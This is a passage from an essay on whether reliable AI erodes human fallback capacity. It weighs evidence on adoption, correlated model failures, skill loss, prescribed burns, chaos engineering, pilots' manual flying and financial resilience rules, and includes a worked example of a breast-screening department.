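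Narayanan and Kapoor also object that organizations adopt new technology slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took about 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factories first had to be redesigned around it. In areas such as criminal justice and insurance, most software for predicting people's behavior still relies on decades-old statistical methods. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply that predicts AI will be more transformative than any earlier technology, grants that adoption is slow where safety is at stake.

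AI adoption has been much faster in programming, as Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code shows. The objection therefore applies well to hospitals and courts but poorly to software companies. But hospitals also use software, so they could come to depend on AI through their suppliers before any doctor uses it.

People may also stop investing in a skill before AI can replace it, which Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. A student who expects AI to take over a profession has less reason to spend years training for it, and an employer has less reason to train anyone. But expectation alone does not always shrink a profession. In the best-known example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but hospitals kept hiring them, and American programs offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

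Overall, this premise has good support in software, but in safety-critical work it is still mostly a forecast.

### 4. Nobody sees how far it has gone

An employer can find out what its staff can do without AI by taking it away for a day. Narayanan and Kapoor also list auditing and monitoring among many ways to control AI without having a person approve every decision.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to the idea that a whole society could drift into dependence unopposed. In his view, accounts such as that of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice what is happening, organize against it and change its course.

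Audits can fail, however. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on signs that someone was already treating the sepsis. Those tests were of the AI itself, and a company needs such tests to sell its product. Companies have less reason to test their staff without the AI, because doing so loses a day's output and no customer asks for the result.

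Public resistance is also more likely to be about effects that people can see. People notice when a company lays off half its staff, but few outsiders would notice that the other half can no longer do the work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth could likewise hide a loss of human influence over the economy.

Even careful audits can miss a shared weakness. Suppose 20 hospitals each plan to hire ten temporary radiologists from the same agency if their AI fails, and the agency has 30. Each hospital's plan looks sound, but the agency can staff only three hospitals at once. An auditor would have to compare the plans to find the problem.

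The change is therefore hidden mostly because few organizations look for it. That makes this premise the easiest of the six to disprove through a deliberate search, although someone would have to fund that search.

### 5. Fallback capacity takes longer to rebuild than to lose

This premise is doubtful for individual skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors did not do significantly worse after losing their AI than before they had it, and people generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. An accountant who has not prepared a tax return by hand for three years probably needs only weeks of practice to relearn how.

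A company can dismiss a department in a month, but a profession that has stopped training beginners needs many years to produce new experts. Kulveit and colleagues add that a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while human expertise cannot be copied. Companies can therefore hand work to AI much faster than they could return it to people.

Rebuilding time matters only if the AI is unavailable for longer than the fallback can last. Most outages last hours, which is too short a time to retrain a workforce. The premise becomes important if a regulator bans a model, its maker goes bankrupt, or engineers discover a flaw that takes months to fix. Even then, customers may be able to switch to another company's model. The premise is true of whole professions, but it matters only for failures far longer than any that a major AI service has yet had.

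### 6. Serious failures remain possible and can hit many users at once

During an outage, customers can switch to another provider if that provider does not share the fault and has enough spare capacity. To catch wrong answers from an AI, they can have a second AI check them. Both precautions help, but less than one might expect.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured how well a second model catches errors on a task where models had to find the right point in an image. Asking GPT-6.1 again caught only 17% of its errors, because it mostly repeated them. Asking a different company's model caught 61%. These percentages come from just 23 errors, but other measurements in the paper show the same pattern. Two runs of one model chose the same wrong point in 64% to 83% of its errors, while two different models did so in 29% to 48%.

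If two models were each wrong 1% of the time and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about one case in 10,000. If the second model catches 61% of the first one's errors, 39 wrong answers in 10,000 get through, which is much better than the 100 with no check but still many more than the one expected if the errors were unrelated.

A more thorough check, in which the second model looked at an enlarged part of the image, caught 68% to 78% of the remaining errors. But the models then settled only 85% to 88% of the cases. People have to handle the rest, which are probably harder than average. Bainbridge observed that automation in industrial plants can leave people with the hardest part of the job.

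People who rely on the same AI model also share its weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of most catastrophic scenarios, compare this with the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, argues for defenses spread across society over a single chokepoint.

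This is the best supported of the six premises. Neither side disputes that many users can fail together, but they disagree about how bad that would be.

### No creditor to demand repayment

Meng's model treats dependence on AI as a kind of debt. A serious objection is that Minsky's booms end in forced selling when borrowers can't make their payments, but nobody can demand repayment from a person who has forgotten how to write code. That person can rely on the AI for as long as it keeps working.

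For organizations that rely on AI, the nearest equivalent to a creditor is a deadline. If the AI fails, a hospital still has patients arriving, and a law firm still owes its clients the work it promised at AI speed. Both have to hire substitutes at once, which may bid up the price. But this forced buying is less destructive than forced selling. If several hospitals compete for the same 30 radiologists, the radiologists' pay rises, but they can read the same number of scans whoever hires them. A forced sale of shares can wipe out the capital of a bank that took no part in the sale.

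Customers who switch providers can cause a cascade of failures. Suppose three AI companies each serve 100 million people and have enough computers for 120 million. If one company fails and its customers divide equally between the other two, each of those will have 150 million. If they turn away the excess, 60 million people will lose service. If the overload instead makes one of them fail, the last company will have all 300 million and will probably fail too. To prevent this, each company would need enough computers for 150 million people, 50% more than it normally uses, which is expensive.

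Apart from such overloads, dependence on AI makes an outage more harmful but not more likely, so the closest older case is the levee, not the bank.

### Lifts, calculators and electricity

People depend on many reliable machines without the disaster the argument seems to predict. Bownds (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, quotes an essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who points out that no single person knows how to make even a pencil. It takes foresters, miners, chemists and others, each relying on the rest. This dependence made people richer, and hardly anyone would want to go back.

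The pencil is an imperfect comparison because somebody still practices each of those skills, whereas a profession that hands its work to AI may have nobody left who practices its skills. Lifts, calculators and electricity are better comparisons because machines took over work that people used to do.

| | How a failure shows | How many users fail together | What remains as a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
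| Lifts | The lift stops | Those in one building, or more in a power cut | Stairs, which building codes require |
| Calculators | The screen goes blank | Usually one | Another calculator, or arithmetic learned at school |
| Electricity | The lights go out | Up to hundreds of millions | Generators in hospitals and other essential buildings |
| AI | An outage is obvious, but a wrong answer may not be | Up to hundreds of millions | Other models, and people who still have the skill |

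Lifts are the most reassuring case. They usually fail one at a time, and a safety brake stops the car if its rope breaks. Tall buildings would be nearly useless without lifts, but architects still have to include stairs.

The evidence on calculators is more mixed than the usual dismissal ("people said the same thing about the calculator") suggests. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis of 79 studies, which the website Uncommonplaces cites, found that students who used calculators did not lose their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade. This suggests that the danger is greatest for children who are still learning the basics. In *Spare Capacity*, Kotsko believes that adults' mental arithmetic has declined a great deal. Kotsko's more important point is that people without a feel for numbers can't tell when they have typed one in wrongly, so they can't use even a perfect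 calculator safely.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI differs from calculators because it can take over more of the thinking. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user still has to know what to calculate and why. AI can increasingly handle that part too, so its users have less reason to keep the understanding that would let them notice a mistake.

The history of electricity supports the claim that failures become rarer but worse. In August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, and Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. A blackout in 1903 would have done far less harm because so few people had electric power. But the benefits of reliable electricity are vastly greater than the damage from its rare failures, and nobody concludes that the city would be better off with a less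 reliable supply. The case therefore counts against the claim that reliability backfires.

People deliberately kept the stairs, the generators and the arithmetic lessons, so these comparisons don't show that fallbacks are unnecessary. People also had a long time to decide what to keep. Electricity spread over decades, while ChatGPT passed a billion users less than four years after its release. AI could be worse than any of the three older technologies because its errors can go unnoticed, and a shared model could spread one error to as many people as the largest blackouts have affected.

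In other ways, AI failures are milder than floods or forest fires. An outage does not itself destroy property, and most customers have their service back the same day. Engineers can often undo a bad update by restoring the previous version of a model, while a flooded house or burned forest takes far longer to restore. AI systems also keep detailed records, so investigators may be able to find every case that a faulty version handled. These advantages reduce the harm from a short failure much more than the harm from an error that goes unnoticed for a year.

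In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. Cars and social media changed society in ways nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. They regret not making it clearer in their first essay that resilience, the ability to absorb unexpected harm, matters for gradual and diffuse problems as well as catastrophes. So even strong proponents of comparing AI with older technologies want society to keep some slack.

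### Whether the argument could be proved wrong

If AI works well for 30 years, someone who accepts the argument can still say that the eventual failure will be even worse. So, like Minsky's hypothesis, the argument can't be falsified in its general form.

A more precise version of the argument could be tested and found false by comparing two groups of companies that use the same kind of AI for the same share of their work, one with several long outages behind it and one with none. If calm erodes fallback capacity, the companies without outages should do worse when they lose the AI. If both groups do equally badly, they depend on AI, but the calm did not cause that dependence. If both manage well, the worry was misplaced for that kind of work. A large AI disaster alone would not confirm the argument, because rare large failures would happen even if nobody had become careless.

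### A breast screening department

Refusing to use reliable AI can lead to deaths, and breast screening gives a good idea of how many cancers might go undetected without it. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas, so most needed only one reader and the number of readings fell by 44%. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using the AI still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it.

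Suppose a department screens 50,000 women a year and has ten radiologists, who each do 10,000 readings. If it gets the trial's results, it will find 70 more cancers a year with the AI. That is what it would give up by refusing. (Finding a cancer is not the same as saving a life, since some cancers would never have caused harm.)

The AI then runs for three years without the staff noticing a failure. This calm period could hide errors, because a missed cancer may come to light only when a woman finds a lump a year later, and even then nobody may connect it with the AI. The head of the department may understand this, but she still saves four salaries by keeping only six radiologists, who are enough for the 56,000 readings the department now needs.

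Every woman still gets her results on time, so the department looks as strong as before. The change would show if the AI were unavailable for a day. Six radiologists can do 60,000 readings a year, enough to read each mammogram once but not twice. The department could therefore still screen everyone during an outage, though less thoroughly, so it would be hard to call the staff cuts reckless.

The department would be much worse off if it went further and let the AI clear most mammograms alone. With two radiologists left, it could read only 20,000 of the 50,000 mammograms without the AI. Replacing the others could take years, because a radiologist needs about five years of specialist training after medical school. The department could hire from elsewhere, unless other departments had made the same cuts and lost their AI at the same time.

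A faulty update could be worse than an outage. Suppose 100 such departments use the same AI, and an update makes it overlook one type of tumor. The radiologists have come to rely on its marks, so detection falls to 4.0 per 1,000, below the level before AI. If this lasts six months, the departments will miss 6,000 cancers that they would have found with the AI working properly, far more than any single radiologist could miss.

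Even so, the AI would not have backfired. The departments would have to use the faulty version 58% of the time to find fewer cancers overall than they did with the old system. A fault lasting six months in every ten years is present only 5% of the time. The disaster would be real, but adopting the AI would still have been right, at least judging by the number of cancers found.

The number of cancers missed depends largely on how soon the departments notice the fault. A single department would normally find about 27 cancers a month and would now find about 17. A month that bad happens by chance roughly once every three years, so the staff might reasonably wait for more evidence. If all 100 departments pooled their results, they would see about 1,670 cancers in a month instead of 2,670, a drop too large to be chance. Sharing one model spread the fault to every department, but it would also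 make the fault easy to detect. If the pooled figures led the departments to withdraw the update after one month instead of six, they would miss 1,000 cancers instead of 6,000.

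## Planned interruptions and compulsory practice

The breast screening department could switch off its AI for a day to see how well staff cope without it. If calm itself reduces safety margins, small planned interruptions like this should help restore them. They would also test the theory, because they should help little where margins are thin for other reasons.

A deliberate disturbance can serve three purposes. An interruption reveals hidden dependence, as when Google takes down its lock service Chubby on purpose. Practice maintains a skill. A controlled release removes something that has built up, such as fuel on a forest floor. A day without AI might show the department that its radiologists had become slow, but it would hardly make them faster. Evidence that a disturbance serves one purpose well is therefore little reason to think it serves the other two.

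### Burning forests on purpose

The best evidence for controlled release comes from *prescribed burns*, in which crews light mild fires in suitable weather to remove fuel. Davis, Peeler and colleagues (2024), in *Tamm review*, combined 40 studies of wildfires that later reached treated conifer forests in the western United States. In forests where severe fires used to be uncommon, wildfires were on average 62% less severe on land crews had already burned than on untreated land. Where crews had thinned the trees and then burned, the reduction was 72%. Thinning alone, which can leave cut branches on the ground, reduced severity by 27%, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

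These comparisons are better evidence for the effect of fuel than the historical records, because drought and warming affect treated and untreated land alike. The size of the effect is less certain. Managers do not choose which land to treat at random, and Davis, Peeler and colleagues point out that places where crews burned without thinning may have had less fuel to begin with. A 2025 study by Makoto Kelp found that prescribed burns reduced severity by only 16%, according to UCAR's *New research by NOAA C&GC Fellow shows prescribed burns reduce fire intensity*.

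The benefit also fades, so managers have to keep repeating the work. Across all treatments, the reduction was 66% when the wildfire came within ten years of treatment and 28% when it came later.

California's chaparral shrubland provides a check on the theory, because suppression did not cause much build-up of fuel there, so burning should achieve less. Stanford University's *Prescribed burns could cut California wildfire smoke by 10%* (2026) reports that Iván Higuera-Mendieta and Marshall Burke found this pattern. They studied mild wildfires as a stand-in for prescribed burns, because California has done too little prescribed burning to study directly. In conifer forests, a mild fire at first cut the risk of a very severe one on the same land by 92%. In shrubland, the protection faded within four years and did not clearly extend to very severe fires.

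Prescribed burning always produces smoke now, but it prevents smoke later only if a wildfire reaches the burned area. In the United States, wildfires reach only about 7% of prescribed burns within ten years, according to The Nature Conservancy's *Prescribed fire is unlikely to reduce net PM2.5 emissions in most locations* (2026). A burn that emits one ton of fine particles would have to prevent about 14 tons when a wildfire does reach it to offset its emissions on average. In the study that the organization summarizes, burns typically prevented only 0.06 tons for each ton emitted.

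Higuera-Mendieta and Burke are more optimistic about California's conifer forests. They estimate that burning 500,000 acres a year from 2010 would have raised smoke pollution by about half in the early years but cut it by about 10% over the whole decade. Their simulation includes the record smoke of 2020 and 2021, and counts protection up to 5 kilometers beyond the burned land. Both results could be right, because burning reduces total smoke sooner where severe wildfires are more likely. Besides affecting smoke, prescribed burns can save forests and houses, and about 99% of them stay under control, but a few have escaped and become disasters, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why setting forest fires on purpose prevents extreme blazes*.

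### Breaking software on purpose

Netflix has a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, while engineers are standing by to fix any weakness it reveals. Netflix (2011) explained that the next time a server fails at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, nobody should notice.

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that all of Netflix's engineers came to routinely design their services to survive the loss of a server. Netflix also ran monthly drills that simulated the loss of an entire Amazon data center region. The company repeats its tests because engineers change the system hundreds of times a day, so old results soon become a poor guide to the current system.

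A later Netflix platform makes one service fail for a small group of users, such as 1%, and compares them with an unaffected group of the same size. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that these experiments found several wrongly set time limits and some services that were more important to the business than their owners had thought. The underestimated services are a clear case of hidden dependence. The wrong time limits are weaker support for the theory, because an engineer could have set them on the first day, before any calm period.

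These tests can do little harm. Suppose an outage would cut off every user for an hour. A test that cuts off 1% of users for one minute does one six-thousandth as much harm, so such tests are worthwhile if more than one in 6,000 prevents an outage of that size, leaving aside the engineers' pay. Netflix limits the damage by automatically stopping a test if it hurts too many customers, and by never letting tests affect more than 5% of traffic in a region.

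Taking down a whole service costs more, though sometimes not much. Google calculates that raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 to a service with revenue of $1 million. A planned outage that lowered availability back to 99.9% would cost the service the same $900, not counting any losses to its users.

A successful test can also give false reassurance. In one test at Netflix, the system handled errors from a particular service well. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the company's internal directory, a kind of failure the test had not covered. Few teams used the testing platform regularly when it was voluntary, so a central team began to generate and run tests itself.

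The best-known evidence that such tests prevent harm comes from an Amazon outage in September 2015. *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018) reports that Netflix was down for a few minutes, while other companies were down for several hours. The drills may not fully explain the difference, because Netflix could also move its traffic to other regions, but they probably helped ensure that the move worked.

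Many companies now use this approach, called *chaos engineering*, but few have measured whether it reduces outages. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 articles by practitioners, 32 of them from vendors' websites. Another review, *Chaos Engineering* (2024), lists 18 articles on measuring resilience but only four on whether the tests produce meaningful insights. The benefit is hard to measure partly because nobody can observe an outage that a test prevented (John Allspaw, quoted in Rosenthal and Jones's book *Chaos Engineering*, 2020).

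### Practicing without the machine

In 2013, after an analysis found an increase in manual flying errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to promote practice in manual flying in a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. Its *Flightpath Management* guidance (2022) recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for practice on ordinary flights. EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious about practice with passengers on board. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages it "when feasible" and asks airlines to consider weather, traffic and workload. American rules require airlines to train pilots in manual flying, but neither regulator's guidance on ordinary flights is binding. Some European airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain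 altitude.

The guidance has not solved the problem. In *ICAO Study*, Massy-Beresford and Broderick report that an International Civil Aviation Organization working group found that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack basic hand-flying skills. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* attributes the lack of skill to restrictive airline policies, too much reliance on simulators, and pilots' fear that monitoring software will flag their flights.

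In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann found a link between recent practice and precise flying, mainly by comparing long-haul pilots with short-haul pilots, who make many more landings. The pilots weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Hand-flying may also be the wrong skill to concentrate on, since the pilots Casner, Geven and colleagues tested in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* had more trouble with mental tasks such as navigation than with hand-flying.

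When the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation, it gave students only a few hours of instruction. That is probably too little to produce skilled navigators, but it keeps instructors and teaching materials in use, so the Navy could expand the training if it had to. There seems to be no public test of how well graduates can still navigate by the stars years later.

AI-free practice has even less evidence behind it. In October 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that half of the world's organizations would require AI-free skills assessments through 2026, but an assessment alone does little to maintain a skill. In medicine, the closest thing to a trial took place at the Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms, where doctors kept their skill. The hospital did not set this up as skills training, and few employers would give up AI for half of their work.

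Practice without AI can also harm patients. If the breast screening department read 5% of its 50,000 mammograms without AI, and the results of the Swedish trial applied, it would find three or four fewer cancers a year. Radiologists could instead write down their own findings before they see the AI's. Each woman would still get the benefit of the AI, though the readings would take some extra time.

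Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice protects people's independence but doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Radiologists could also practice on old mammograms with known outcomes, which would put no patient at risk but might not hold their attention as well as real cases.

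### When practice pays

Suppose practice costs a firm *c* a year, a serious AI failure has a yearly probability *p*, and the failure costs *L* less if the staff have kept their skill. Practice then pays on average when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose a bank uses AI to check payments, and keeping its staff able to check them without AI costs $200,000 a year. In a long AI failure, the staff's skill would save the bank $5 million and save its customers and other banks another $45 million.

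| Yearly chance of failure | Expected saving for the bank | Expected saving for everyone | Is practice worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500,000 | $5 million | Yes, even for the bank alone |
| 1% | $50,000 | $500,000 | Only for society as a whole |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $50,000 | No |

The bank gains from practice only while the yearly chance of failure is above 4%, but society as a whole gains until the chance falls below 0.4%. When better reliability brings the chance between those two figures, the bank drops practice that is still worthwhile for society. At a chance of 1%, the bank would pay for an average of 100 years of practice, $20 million in total, before a failure in which the practice saved it $5 million. A competitor that skipped the practice would have lower costs nearly every year.

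Below 0.4%, even society does better without compulsory practice. Practice would remain worthwhile only if *L* grew about as fast as *p* fell, which is close to the condition for reliability to backfire. The case for practice therefore usually weakens as AI becomes more reliable.

There are two reasons not to stop practising too early. The bank doesn't know *p*, and ten years without a failure are compatible with a yearly chance of failure of up to about 26%. Skilled staff are also useful while the AI is running, because they are more likely to notice its mistakes. If catching those mistakes saved the bank $200,000 a year, the practice would pay for itself even without an outage.

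### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Regulators can require precautions that a single bank has little reason to take. British financial firms must identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) explains that these rules cover AI whenever an important service depends on it, although the Financial Conduct Authority plans no rules specifically for AI. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also covers AI. It requires firms to test the systems behind critical functions every year and to plan how they would leave the suppliers of those systems.

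Britain's rules also deal with the risk that many firms depend on the same supplier. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system. Regulators can then supervise the services it provides to financial firms. In July 2026 Shelby reported that commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated.

These rules require firms to keep services running, but do not specifically require staff to practice without AI. British firms can choose between paper exercises, simulations and tests on live systems. A paper exercise could assume that 40 employees would take over from the AI within an hour, even if 30 of them have left and the other ten have forgotten how to do the work.

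Shelby therefore argues that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If people are the fallback, the firm needs enough of them, and they must work without the AI often enough to stay capable of it. For example, a bank may use a chatbot for customer service and keep a call center in case the chatbot fails. The call center is a fallback only while it has enough staff to handle all the calls, and the better the chatbot works, the more tempting it is to cut staff. If a bank replaces its old rule-based system for monitoring payments with AI and then dismantles the old system, it may have no fallback, even if its records still list one.

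Outage drills also don't prepare a firm for an AI that keeps answering on time but gradually gets worse. Shelby suggests regularly testing the AI on cases with known answers and switching to the fallback when its accuracy drops below a preset level. This is sensible, but the paper's examples are hypothetical, so it provides no evidence that firms following this advice cope better when their AI fails.
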